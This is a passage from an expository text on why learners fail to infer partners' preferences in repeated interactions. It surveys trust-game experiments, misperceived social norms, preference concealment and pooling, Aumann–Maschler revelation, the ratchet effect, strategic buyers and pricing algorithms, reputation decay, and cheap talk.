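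In some sessions, the computer drew a new type for each sender every round. A student who was too wary to go in as Blue would still go in as Red and see how receivers behaved, and could use what they had seen the next time they were Blue. In other sessions, each sender kept one type throughout, so a permanent Blue who stayed out never saw what any receiver chose. The two kinds of session let us compare, in a laboratory, the player who is brave on some days and timid on others with the player who is always timid.

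By the last 20 rounds, every Red sender was going in and receivers were choosing the square more than 95% of the time. Going in was then worth about $17.35 on average to a Blue sender. The two kinds of session differed in how many Blue senders went in.

| | Types change every round | Types stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Blue senders going in, first 20 rounds | 43% | 47% |
| Blue senders going in, last 20 rounds | 67% | 48% |
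| Receiver choices seen by a typical sender who settled on going in | 61 | 51 |
| Receiver choices seen by a typical sender who settled on staying out | 35 | 1.5 |

From round 61, students could tell the computer to repeat their choice for the rest of the session, and most did. The last two rows of the table give the median number of receiver choices they had seen by then. The typical permanent Blue who settled on staying out had seen a receiver's choice only once or twice, and made no further changes after about round 12. Allowing for chance variation between sessions, Fudenberg and Vespa estimate that fixing the types made Blue senders about 18 percentage points less likely to go in.

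The timing of the receivers' learning made the problem worse. In the first 20 rounds, receivers chose the square only about 80% of the time, so going in was worth an average of $15.40 to a Blue sender, barely more than staying out. A permanent Blue who tried it a few times and gave up may have judged the early odds quite well. Receivers improved as they learned that most of the senders they faced were Red, but by then this sender was no longer observing them.

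About a third of the Blue senders stayed out even when their types kept changing, though they had seen dozens of receivers choose the square. Fudenberg and Vespa ran extra sessions in which the computer used everything senders had seen so far to calculate what going in as Blue would earn on average. This made no difference, so the senders who stayed out were probably not confused about the odds. They may have preferred a certain $15 to a small risk of getting $5. When Fudenberg and Vespa replaced the receivers with a computer that chose the square 95% of the time, even more Blue senders stayed out.

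Caution therefore explains a large part of what looked like a wrong belief. About half of the permanent Blues stayed out, but perhaps a third would have done so even with full information. The missing evidence explains the rest, which is still a substantial effect for a difference that doesn't affect the payoffs of a single round.

Fudenberg and Vespa did not ask senders what they believed, because they worried that asking would change how people played. They inferred that senders held wrong beliefs from the senders' choices and from how little the senders had seen. If a permanent Blue who stayed out cared only about average earnings, they must have thought that receivers chose the square less than 77% of the time, at least 18 points below the true rate.

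Fixed types are also more realistic for many personal traits. Fudenberg and Vespa describe a worker who believes that employers in a better-paid industry discriminate against people with a trait she has. She never takes a job there, so she never finds out whether they do. Workers without that trait move to the industry and learn how employers treat them, but she can't learn from their experience how employers would treat her.

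### What the errors cost

A wrong belief matters less if it costs players little money. In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, Fudenberg and Levine (1997) calculated how much money players in three earlier experiments had failed to earn. They distinguished between losses from ignoring available information and losses that players had no way of knowing how to avoid.

For example, suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game has $10 to divide and always offers $5, which responders always accept. If responders would accept $4 nine times out of ten, offering $4 would earn 0.9 × $6 = $5.40 on average, so the proposer loses 40 cents a game compared with the best offer. But a proposer that has never offered $4 has not seen how responders react to it and may reasonably fear that they would refuse. Given the information it has, it loses nothing. If it had offered $4 many times, seen 90%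 of responders accept, and then gone back to offering $5, it could have avoided the 40-cent loss. A responder, by contrast, always knows that refusing $3 means giving up $3.

The calculation relies on the idea behind self-confirming equilibrium, that players know only what their own play has shown them. When Fudenberg and Levine allowed for this, the average loss was only $0.03 to $0.64 per player, at stakes of $2 to $30. *Is Behavioral Economics Doomed?* (Levine, 2009) reports "knowing" losses of $0.34 and "unknowing" losses, which come from lack of information, of $0.99 for an ultimatum game with $10 at stake.

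Even the "knowing" losses may not be mistakes, because they are losses only of money. A responder who refuses $3 may care more about fair treatment than about the money.

A player can be badly wrong about others and still lose very little if several actions earn about the same amount. The small losses implied a narrow range of play in only one of the three experiments. A small loss also gives the player little reason to look for the error. But such errors can be expensive: in the video study, each refusal to trust gave up an average of €4.50 on a stake of €7.50.

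### Competitive players who create their own evidence

In all these cases, the learner lacks some evidence. *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others* (Kelley and Stahelski, 1970) describes people who have plenty of evidence but have influenced it themselves. Kelley and Stahelski studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both compete.

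Kelley and Stahelski distinguished players who approached the game cooperatively from those who approached it competitively. When the two kinds played each other, the cooperative player soon began to compete in self-defence. The competitive player then judged that the partner had been competitive all along. Competitive people get this response from almost everyone, so they come to think that other people are all competitive. Cooperative people get cooperation from some partners and competition from others, so they learn that people vary.

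Suppose a cooperative partner cooperates in the first of 50 rounds and then copies the other player's previous move. A player who always competes will see this partner cooperate in round 1 and compete in the next 49. A competitive partner would compete in all 50. The two partners differ only in the first round, which the player can easily dismiss as a mistake or a trick. The player could find out more by cooperating once and seeing whether the partner cooperates again, but does not want to cooperate.

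The competitive player correctly expects the partner to compete in the next round, but is wrong about the partner's preferences, because the partner would rather they both cooperated. More rounds of the same play strengthen the player's expectation without correcting the mistake about preferences. The player doesn't consider how far the partner's behaviour is a response to the player's own.

Schlenker and Goldman (1978), in *Cooperators and Competitors in Conflict*, note that some data seem to contradict the account's basic predictions, and that other researchers had seriously questioned how general it is. Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981), in *Role enactment versus typology*, also concluded that earlier tests had left its validity in some doubt. People often assume that others are like themselves, so a competitive person might expect competition before playing. A survey could not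 show whether that belief came from experience or from projecting their own attitudes onto others. The claim that competitive players provoke competition is better supported than the claim that this is how they formed their view of human nature.

### Acquaintances who misjudge each other's opinions

People can also spend years around each other without learning what the others think about an important subject. In Saudi Arabia, the custom of guardianship long gave men the final say on whether their wives could work. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied what men thought about this in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). They gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30. The men in each group came from the same part of the city, and many knew each other.

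Each man said anonymously whether he thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, and then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed. The men earned money for accurate guesses. About 87% of the men agreed, but roughly three quarters of them guessed too low.

Bursztyn and colleagues then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group. At the end of the session, each man could take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. About 32% of the informed men chose the service, against 23% of the others. Several months later, the wives of about 16% of the informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. The difference in employment was much smaller. The men's own views on women's work hardly needed to change, because many of them had apparently wanted their wives to be free to work but feared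 what other men would think.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran offers an explanation of why friends and neighbours had not already corrected each other. He uses the term "preference falsification" for when social pressure leads people to state a preference in public that differs from their private one. In his account, people deciding what to say weigh any effect that speaking out would have on the outcome, how others would treat them, and the satisfaction of being honest. One person's opinion rarely changes a social custom, so they usually choose between protecting their reputation and being honest. If reputation matters more to them, they say what they think others want to hear.

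Suppose that in a group of 100 men, 87 support women working and 13 oppose it. All 13 opponents speak freely because they believe custom is on their side, but only nine supporters do. Anyone listening hears nine men in favour and 13 against, so support appears to be about 41%. A supporter who believes this figure will decide it is wiser to say nothing, and his silence helps mislead the others.

More conversation doesn't help these men, though they may discuss the subject often, because each new conversation has the same bias as the ones before. A man who keeps quiet only wants to avoid disapproval, and he gains no bargaining advantage over his listener. A count of anonymous answers, which ordinary acquaintance never supplies, finally corrected the belief.

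The experiment shows that the men were wrong and that correcting them changed what they did, but not that preference falsification was the reason they had stayed wrong. Opinions may have changed faster than people noticed, so that the men accurately remembered what their friends had thought some years before. Also, when the true share is 87%, there is much more room to guess too low than too high, so even random errors would make people look too pessimistic on average.

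### Calibration, caution and motive

That last problem also affects the video study. Someone with no idea how many strangers would share the money might well say about half, and participants said 52%. If the true share had been 20%, the same guess would have made them look naive instead of cynical. The proposers in Bellemare and colleagues' Dutch ultimatum experiment fit this explanation. They overestimated the chance that a low offer would be accepted and underestimated the chance for a near-even one, as people would if they were unsure and kept their guesses near the middle.

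Poor calibration can explain why people start with a wrong estimate, but not why the error lasts longer when they get feedback only after they trust someone. People are also not always too cynical about others. In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy asked players for their beliefs in a centipede game, where two people take turns choosing whether to claim the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Some players were altruistic, and their opponents had correct beliefs about this.

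Cautious people may withhold trust without being wrong about anyone. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes an experiment by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser in which players chose between a certain $10 and a risk that paid $15 if it went well and $8 if it went badly. The risky option pays more on average if the chance of success is above 2/7, or about 29%. In one version, a lottery decided the result. In another, it depended on whether a real partner honoured the player's trust. Players stated the lowest chance of success at which they would take the risk.

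Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) report that players asked for at least a 37% chance of a good outcome with the lottery and 54% with a partner. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that people dislike being betrayed as well as losing the money, though a later study by Hong and Bohnet only partly reproduced the result. The kind of caution measured also matters. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi cite research by Daniel Houser and colleagues that found no systematic relation between willingness to trust and general attitude to risk.

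Dislike of betrayal can't explain an estimate of 52% when the truth is 80%, because it affects what people do, not how many strangers they expect to be honest. But it can make a wrong estimate last longer. Someone who thinks that 45% of partners are trustworthy would accept a lottery with those odds but refuse to trust a person, so they would get no evidence about people even if the true figure was 80%. Caution may also lower the estimates themselves. According to error management theory, people underestimate others' trustworthiness because misplaced trust does more harm than missed opportunities. That might account for some of the nine-point gap that remained after full feedback in the video study.

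People may also send money without expecting any back. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report an experiment by James Cox in which people sent an average of $5.97 to a partner who could send money back and $3.63 to one who couldn't. Much of what looks like trust in the partner may therefore be generosity.

Motivated belief would be harder to correct than any of these. Estadieu and Langer (2026) argue in *When distrust is misplaced, social and democratic bonds weaken* that people avoid or dismiss information from those who challenge their core beliefs, and read ambiguous actions as confirming their distrust. They add that withdrawing from someone leaves fewer chances to revise the first judgement, so the motive and the missing feedback may both help preserve a wrong belief. Their paper is a commentary with no new data.

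*Undersociality* similarly combines several causes to explain why people underestimate how positively others will respond to attempts to connect with them. One cause is that people learn from the conversations they start but not from those they avoid. The other two are uncertainty about whether the other person will respond, and differences in how two people see the same friendly act. These two could produce a wrong expectation before any conversation takes place, and avoidance could then preserve it.

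Feedback helps only if people accept what it appears to show. In the video study, a stranger either returned the money or did not, so participants had little room to reinterpret the result. Everyday kindness is more ambiguous. *No good deed goes unquestioned* argues that cynicism persists because people reinterpret good deeds as self-interested. A cynic could watch a partner reciprocate repeatedly and attribute it to concern for reputation. Some partners do behave well for that reason, so the suspicion will sometimes be correct.

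## Partners who hide their preferences

Premise 4, that the partner does not hide its preferences, fails when the partner gains more from the learner's mistake than it loses by acting against its immediate wishes.

### Pooling in the trust game

Suppose a selfish partner meets the same learner in every round, and the learner trusts it until the first exploitation and never afterwards. The partner gets 2 a round if it reciprocates, or 3 once and then 1 in every later round if it exploits. With a discount factor of *d*, reciprocating is worth 2/(1 − *d*) and exploiting is worth 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so the partner reciprocates whenever *d* is above one half. A fair-minded partner also reciprocates, because it prefers that result anyway.

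Game theorists call it pooling when agents with different preferences act alike. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1 in every round. The two reciprocating partners in the second section also acted alike, but neither was pretending. The selfish partner here is pretending, and would exploit the learner at once if its actions did not affect the learner's future trust.

Pooling can end suddenly. Suppose the partner's discount factor is 0.9 and the payoffs in one round are ten times as large as usual. If the partner exploits the learner in that round, it gains an extra 10 but loses the learner's trust, and with it 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 9. So the partner exploits the learner for the first time in that round, even if it has reciprocated a thousand times before. The learner gets nothing in that round, but would have got 10 by withholding trust.

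Clifton's responder hides its preferences by refusing low offers to seem tough, and the Saudi men who kept quiet about women's work wanted to avoid disapproval. When a partner hides its preferences to get a better deal from the learner, theorists can often calculate how much it will hide and for how long.

### How much a well-informed player reveals

In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied how a player should use information that its opponent lacks, when acting on that information may reveal it. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) surveys the theory they founded and works through the following example.

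In each round, the partner chooses Top or Bottom while the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. The game is zero-sum, and the table shows the partner's gain, which equals the learner's loss.

| Payoffs | Partner's choice | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A | Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| B | Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| B | Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Before the first round, a coin toss decides whether the payoffs are A or B for the whole game, and only the partner sees the result. After each round, each player sees the other's move, but the learner doesn't see how much it has paid. The example depends on this unusual assumption, because a learner that paid 4 after playing Left would know at once that the payoffs were A. The assumption is more natural in some of Renault's other illustrations, such as a market in which traders bargain over an asset without knowing its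 exact final value.

If the partner ignores what it knows, the learner can only respond to the average of A and B. It then loses 2 on average with Left or Middle, and 0 with Right whichever row the partner plays. So the learner plays Right, and the partner earns nothing.

The partner could play Top under A and Bottom under B, which would earn it 2 a round if the learner kept playing Right. But the learner infers from the row which payoffs apply and switches to Middle under A or Left under B, so the partner again earns nothing.

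The partner does better by revealing part of what it knows. Before the first round, it picks a row at random, choosing Top with probability 3/4 if the payoffs are A and 1/4 if they are B. It then plays that row in every round. Top is three times as likely under A as under B, so a learner that sees Top raises its probability of A from 1/2 to 3/4. At that belief, its average costs are:

- Left: ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 0 = 3
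- Middle: ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 1
- Right: ¾ × 2 + ¼ × (−2) = 1

Whatever the learner does, its expected loss is at least 1. If it sees Bottom, the probability it assigns to A falls to 1/4, and the same calculation with Left and Middle exchanged gives the same bound. The partner therefore earns 1 a round on average.

After the first round, the partner plays the same row whatever the payoffs are, so its later actions carry no more information about them. A learner that saw Top in the first round will still put the probability of A at 3/4 after ten thousand rounds, even though it knows the partner's strategy and has updated correctly.

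### The general rule

Let *p* be the probability that the learner gives to A, and let *u*(*p*) be the partner's average payoff per round if it reveals nothing and the learner's belief stays at *p*. In the example, Left costs the learner 4*p*, Middle costs 4(1 − *p*), and Right costs either 4*p* − 2 or 2 − 4*p*, depending on the row. The partner picks the row that makes Right more expensive, and the learner picks the cheapest column. This gives

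*u*(*p*) = the smallest of 4*p*, 4(1 − *p*) and |4*p* − 2|

| Probability of A | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*(*p*) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Concave envelope of *u* | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The concave envelope is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. On a graph, it looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the curve. Aumann and Maschler proved that the partner's long-run value is the height of this envelope at the learner's initial belief.

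The partner can reach the envelope by splitting the learner's belief. If the initial belief is a weighted average of several others, the partner can randomise its actions so that the learner moves to each of them with probability equal to its weight. Suppose the learner initially assigns probability 3/8 to A, and the partner plays Top with probability 1/2 under A and 1/10 under B. Top then moves the learner's belief in A to 3/4, and Bottom moves it to 1/4. The partner earns 1 at either belief, but would earn 0.5 if it revealed nothing.

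The partner can't earn more than this in the long run because it profits from its knowledge only by acting differently under A and B, which reveals some of that knowledge and moves the learner's belief. The belief has to stay between 0 and 1, and Renault shows that this limits its average movement per round to an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. In the example, the partner can average at most 1.4 over 100 rounds and 1.04 over 10,000.

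The shape of *u* therefore determines how much the learner finds out. In another of Renault's examples, the partner earns 1 from Top and Left under A, 1 from Bottom and Right under B, and 0 otherwise. If it uses its knowledge openly, it expects ½ in the first round and nothing afterwards. If it tosses a coin in every round, it averages ¼ per round. In this game *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is concave, so a partner that expects many rounds reveals nothing. In a third example *u* is convex, and the partner can reveal everything without lowering its payoff.

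*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) points out that when the payoffs never change, the informed player has an optimal strategy that reveals information only in the first stage. If the player uses it, later rounds give the learner no new evidence. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends Aumann and Maschler's formula to a wider class of games, in which no finite number of rounds affects the final payoff.

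The learner can limit its losses without finding out whether A or B is true. Elon Kohlberg showed in 1975 that it can track what its average loss so far would be under each, and choose actions that keep both averages low. For instance, if the partner always plays Top, the learner can play Middle and Right equally often and lose an average of 1 under both A and B. It doesn't need a theory of what the partner is trying to do, but it still loses 1 more per round than it would if it knew the payoffs.

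In most relationships the learner knows its own payoffs and wants to know the partner's preferences only to predict what the partner will do. Pęski studies this case in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, including equilibria in which the informed player reveals information in only a limited number of rounds. The players' interests need not be directly opposed in this case, but the partner may still have good reason to reveal little, as buyers often do.

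### The ratchet effect

In planned economies, a factory that exceeded its target one year could expect a higher target the next, so managers held output back. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it also appears when a seller deals repeatedly with the same buyer.

Suppose a seller rents out a machine one day at a time. The buyer values a day's use at either 4 or 10, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. In a single transaction, the seller would charge 10 and earn 5 on average, since a price of 4 would earn only 4.

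In a long relationship, a buyer that pays more than 4 reveals that it values the machine at 10, and the seller can charge it 10 from then on. If it refuses and the seller believes it values the machine at 4, the buyer saves 6 on every later day. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no fixed end, those savings are worth 6 × 0.9/0.1 = 54. To get the buyer to reveal its value, the seller would have to offer a price of 10 − 54 = −44, which means paying the buyer 44 to take the machine. But a buyer that values it at 4 would accept that offer too, and then stop renting when the price went up, so the seller cannot find a price that only the buyer with the higher value would accept.

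Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole analysed long but finite relationships of this kind in "Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics" (1988). They found that if the discount factor is above one half and the seller can't commit itself to future prices, it charges the low price until close to the end. With the numbers above, working backwards from the last day gives this result:

| Days remaining | Price | What the seller learns |
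|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 4 | Nothing, because both buyers accept |
| Two | 4.60 | The buyer's value, because only a buyer at 10 accepts |
| One | 10 to a buyer that accepted 4.60, otherwise 4 | Nothing new |

The seller learns the buyer's value with one day left to use that information. If the seller could have committed at the start to charging 10 every day, a buyer whose value is 10 would have gained nothing by refusing, and the seller would have earned an average of 5 a day instead of 4.

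In "Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers" (2013), Kareem Amin, Afshin Rostamizadeh and Umar Syed studied sellers that can commit to a pricing algorithm. The seller announces the algorithm, and the buyer chooses its responses to maximise its own discounted gains. Amin and his coauthors measure the seller's regret, which for a buyer with a fixed value is the revenue the seller loses compared with selling at that value in every round.

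One of their algorithms starts with a high price and cuts it by a fixed percentage after every refusal. Once the buyer accepts, the price never changes again, so the buyer doesn't have to fear that accepting will lead to a higher price. It can still gain by waiting for the next cut. If each cut multiplies the price by β and the relationship has no fixed end, a buyer with value *v* and discount factor *d* accepts the first price at or below

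*v*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *d*β)

| Buyer's discount factor | Highest price it accepts, with 10% cuts | Highest price it accepts, with 1% cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% of its value | 99% of its value |
| 0.9 | 53% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 50% |

With smaller price cuts, the seller gets a better price from a patient buyer but waits longer for its first sale. If the price starts at twice the buyer's value and the discount factor is 0.9, the buyer refuses 13 times with 10% cuts and 78 times with 1% cuts. A seller that expects enough rounds can accept the longer wait, and Amin and colleagues show that its regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

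They also prove that no algorithm can fully overcome the buyer's patience. The worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to the buyer's effective horizon, which in a long relationship is about 1/(1 − *d*) rounds, or 10 rounds at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. If the buyer doesn't discount at all, the seller's loss per round never goes away. So a longer relationship helps the seller only to the extent that the buyer is less patient than the seller.

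### Learning that the partner can prevent

A player's Stackelberg value is the most it could get by committing to a strategy if the other player then plays its best reply. If the other player has several equally good replies, the usual definition assumes it chooses the one that is best for the committed player. To find the right strategy, a player needs to know how the other will reply, and so needs to know the other's preferences. Computer scientists have designed many algorithms with which a player that starts without this knowledge can reach its Stackelberg value through repeated play.

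*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this is still possible when both players plan for the long run. The players repeatedly play one game, drawn at random from a set with probabilities they both know. The partner knows which game it is. The learner has at most an imperfect signal, which shows the true game with some probability below 1 and otherwise shows one drawn at random from the same set. Each player chooses an algorithm for the whole interaction. A pair of algorithms is a pure equilibrium if neither player could raise its long-run average payoff by switching algorithms.

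Two of their theorems show how unequal the players' positions are:

- Theorem 3.1: for every set of games and every distribution over it, there is a pure equilibrium in which the fully informed player's average payoff approaches at least its Stackelberg value, whichever game chance picks.
- Theorem 3.2: for any limit on the signal's reliability short of certainty, there is a distribution of games for which the less informed player falls short in every pure equilibrium. Its average payoff stays below its expected Stackelberg value by a fixed amount, however many rounds they play.

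The proof of the second theorem uses two games that differ only in the partner's preferences. In the version where the learner has no signal, one partner prefers Top whatever the learner does, while the other partner's best choice depends on what the learner does.

| Partner plays | Learner plays | Learner gets | Stubborn partner gets | Flexible partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Left | 1 | 16 | 1 |
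| Top | Right | −32 | 16 | 0 |
| Bottom | Left | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Against a stubborn partner, the learner should play Left and get a payoff of 1. Against a flexible one, it should commit to Right, because the partner's best reply is then Bottom, which gives the learner 2. If the two partners are equally likely, the learner's expected Stackelberg value is 1.5.

To earn 1.5, the learner has to play Left against a stubborn partner and Right against a flexible one, so it has to tell them apart. But a flexible partner gets only 0.1 a round once the learner has identified it. If the flexible partner behaves exactly like a stubborn one, the learner plays Left, because Right could lose it 32, and the flexible partner gets 1. Any pair of algorithms that gave the learner 1.5 would therefore give the flexible partner a reason to switch to imitating a stubborn one, so the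 pair can't be an equilibrium.

A fairly good signal doesn't solve the problem, because the same construction works with larger payoffs. For a signal that reveals the game up to 90% of the time, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues replace the 16 with 304 and the −32 with −608.

The learner can fall short of its Stackelberg value for two reasons. It may never learn enough about the game, or it may learn enough but be unable to use that knowledge, because if its algorithm did use it, the partner would have switched to an algorithm that kept the learner from finding out. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct an equilibrium of the second kind, in which the learner becomes certain of the game but still doesn't get its Stackelberg value. They also prove that a learner can always reach that value, in some equilibrium, if its knowledge comes from an outside source that becomes accurate enough over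 time. The partner can't shut off such a source by changing how it plays.

When neither player starts out fully informed, the player with the better signal may end up knowing less than the other. The less informed player can sometimes learn exactly which game it is playing from a single round's payoffs, while the better informed player learns nothing from that round.

These results concern particular games, and the first theorem shows only that a favourable equilibrium exists. Repeated interaction often lets a learner reach its Stackelberg value, but the second theorem shows that a learner cannot always overcome its ignorance by playing for long enough.

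### Partners who give themselves away

The more encouraging results about learning algorithms mostly concern partners that respond myopically, meaning they do whatever is best for them in the current round. The learner in the example above can test such a partner by committing to Right for one round. A flexible partner replies with Bottom, because 0.1 is better than 0, and so reveals itself. A stubborn one replies with Top, which leaves the learner 33 worse off than if it had played Left. If the two types are equally likely, the test raises the learner's expected total payoff when the relationship lasts more than 33 rounds.

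A flexible partner that plans ahead would fail the test deliberately. It gives up 0.1 in that round by replying with Top, but then gets 1 instead of 0.1 in every later round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the earlier successes depended heavily on at least one player not responding as well as it could to the other's algorithm.

Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, studies learning rules that ignore the opponent's payoffs. Some of these rules lead to Nash equilibrium whenever everyone follows them and the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. But a player whose opponent follows such a rule has a reason to abandon its own rule and teach the opponent to behave in a way that benefits the player. Averaged over all games, a player who does this can earn at least the Stackelberg payoff, which is more than it would earn by following the rule.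 Schipper finds exceptions, including games of common interest, where one outcome is best for both players.

A partner can also reveal its preferences because it is learning something else. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) considers firms that hand decisions such as advertising bids to an algorithm. The firm knows what an advertisement is worth to it, but not how the platform sets its prices. The platform is trying to learn the firm's preferences.

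Suppose an advertisement is worth either 4 or 10 to the firm. The platform first sets a reserve price of 7. A firm that values the advertisement at 10 gains 3 each time it bids high, and a firm that values it at 4 loses 3, so a standard algorithm soon bids high increasingly often for the first firm and less and less often for the second. The platform then charges just under 10 or just under 4 for the rest of the relationship, depending on how the firm has bid. The algorithm accepts because the firm still gains slightly from each purchase.

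Okumura proves that this weakness affects every algorithm with no external regret, meaning one whose long-run average payoff is at least as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. Such an algorithm has to respond well to any price that stays fixed for long enough, so its responses depend on the firm's value. A platform that adapts to those responses can end up with almost all of the firm's surplus. The platform can learn the firm's value because the firm's algorithm does not account for what its behaviour reveals.

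Okumura also constructs an algorithm that protects the firm. It first runs a short period of experiments that don't depend on the firm's value and uses the results as a baseline. It then learns as usual while checking the platform's behavior against that baseline. If the results show that the platform is adapting its terms to the firm, the algorithm stops trading permanently. A platform that wants to keep earning revenue therefore has to settle on a stable policy before it knows the firm's value. If the platform never adapts, the algorithm still learns at the best possible rate.

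The algorithm guarantees the firm at least the long-run payoff it would get if the platform offered everyone the terms that maximise revenue given its initial beliefs. The size of the guarantee depends on those beliefs. If the platform believes that 30% of firms value an advertisement at 10 and the rest value it at 4, its best single price is 4, and a firm that values the advertisement at 10 keeps 6 a round. If the platform believes that half of firms value it at 10, its best single price is 10, and the same firm's guaranteed payoff is zero.

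### Reputations that wear out

Partners find it harder to keep hiding their preferences when results depend partly on chance. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved this for a large class of games in "Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations" (2004). In their model, a long-lived player faces a succession of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees a public record of earlier results. The opponents think the long-lived player may be a committed type that always takes the same action, such as reciprocating, but it is actually an ordinary player that would sometimes rather do something else. The record doesn't fully reveal what the player did, just as a customer can't always tell careless work from bad luck. In every equilibrium, the opponents eventually become almost certain that the player is ordinary.

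In the trust game, suppose that a committed partner always intends to reciprocate, but accidents spoil 20% of rounds. If a selfish partner imitated it perfectly, learners would blame every bad result on an accident. The selfish partner could then deliberately exploit them occasionally without losing their trust, so it would have no reason to hold back.

Suppose instead that it exploits learners just often enough that 25% of rounds end badly, and that they know a selfish partner would do this. One bad result then lowers their odds that the partner is committed from 99:1 to about 79:1, which hardly affects their willingness to trust. But the extra bad results add up, and after about 1,200 rounds the odds have typically gone from 99:1 in favour of a committed partner to 99:1 against.

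The theorem doesn't show how soon this happens, and it may happen too late to matter. To a partner with a discount factor of 0.9, anything that happens 1,200 rounds from now is worth almost nothing. Schipper summarises a 1989 result by Fudenberg and Levine about a similar long-lived player. If its opponents think it might be a type that always plays the Stackelberg strategy, its payoff approaches the Stackelberg value as it becomes more patient. A false reputation can therefore give a player most of the payoff that a real one would, even if it eventually fails.

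Cripps and colleagues later extended their theorem to a single long-lived opponent. But the theorem depends on imperfect observation. If learners see every action clearly and a committed partner never makes mistakes, a selfish partner exposes itself the first time it deliberately exploits them. Fear of exposure can then keep it reciprocating for ever, so the learners never find out what it wants.

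Imperfect observation can also favour the partner. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, replaces the single learner in Aumann and Maschler's model with a succession of short-lived ones. If these learners observe past actions perfectly, the formula for the partner's value still holds. If they observe them imperfectly, in some cases the partner can earn strictly more than it could from one permanent learner.

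### Asking the partner

A learner that can't infer a partner's preference from behaviour can ask about it. Because the partner can give any answer without penalty, the answer is informative only if partners with different preferences want the learner to believe different things.

In the trust game, selfish and fair-minded partners both want the learner to trust them. A selfish partner gets 3 if the learner trusts it and 1 otherwise, so it will claim to be fair-minded. A fair-minded partner will make the same claim, so the claim doesn't help the learner tell them apart. Likewise, a buyer that values the machine at 10 will claim to value it at 4, and the flexible partner will claim to be stubborn. By contrast, a guest who prefers tea has no reason to tell the host that they prefer coffee.

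Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cases where the parties' interests partly align in "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982). Suppose a department needs a budget somewhere from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and only the department knows how much it needs. Head office wants to give it exactly that amount, and the department wants 0.1 more. If head office believed every request, a department that needed 0.5 would ask for 0.6. If head office subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the department would ask for 0.7. An exact request can't be credible, because the department always gains by exaggerating a little.

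A vague request can be credible. In the most informative equilibrium, the department says only whether its needs are above or below 0.3, and head office gives it 0.65 if they are above and 0.15 if they are below. A department that needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. Departments that need less prefer 0.15 and those that need more prefer 0.65, so neither group has a reason to lie.

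| How much more the department wants than head office would give | Most distinct answers that can be credible |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

Talk therefore works best between agents whose interests are close. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan later showed that a conversation in which both sides speak can convey more than a single report. It still can't convey everything, because a department that needed 0.5 could act throughout like one that needed 0.6.

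Sometimes the learner can make it safe for the partner to be honest by giving up the power to use the answer against it. If a seller has signed a contract to charge 4 for the next ten years and asks the buyer how much it values the machine, the buyer has little reason to lie, because the seller can't use the answer to raise the price. The answer may still help the seller decide whether to buy a second machine.

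## When the true preference is not among the possibilities considered

A seller that can't get an honest answer from its buyer may still know that the buyer values the machine at either 4 or 10, so the true value is among the possibilities it considers. Under Premise 5, every learner's preference space includes its partner's true preference, with a probability above zero. If this premise fails, a learner can watch an honest partner forever, and even experiment, and still become certain of something false.

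### Improbable, impossible and unimagined preferences

A learner can be badly wrong at the start without violating premise 5. Suppose the learner in the first section had initially put the chance that its partner was fair-minded at one in a million. A typical round with a fair-minded partner multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by about 1.4, so the learner would reach even odds after about 41 rounds.

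A probability of zero stays zero, because updating only multiplies it by a number. A learner may also have assigned no probability to the true preference, not even zero, because it has never thought of that preference. Economists call this unawareness.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, distinguish these two cases with historical examples. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about stagnant water and yellow fever but did not think one could lead to the other. Columbus could not have listed a new continent among the possible results of his voyage. Similarly, a learner may dismiss the idea that its partner is spiteful, or it may not know that anyone could want what its partner wants.

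To identify another agent's true preference, a learner needs a reason to reconsider that preference if it has dismissed it, or needs to come across the idea if it has never thought of it.

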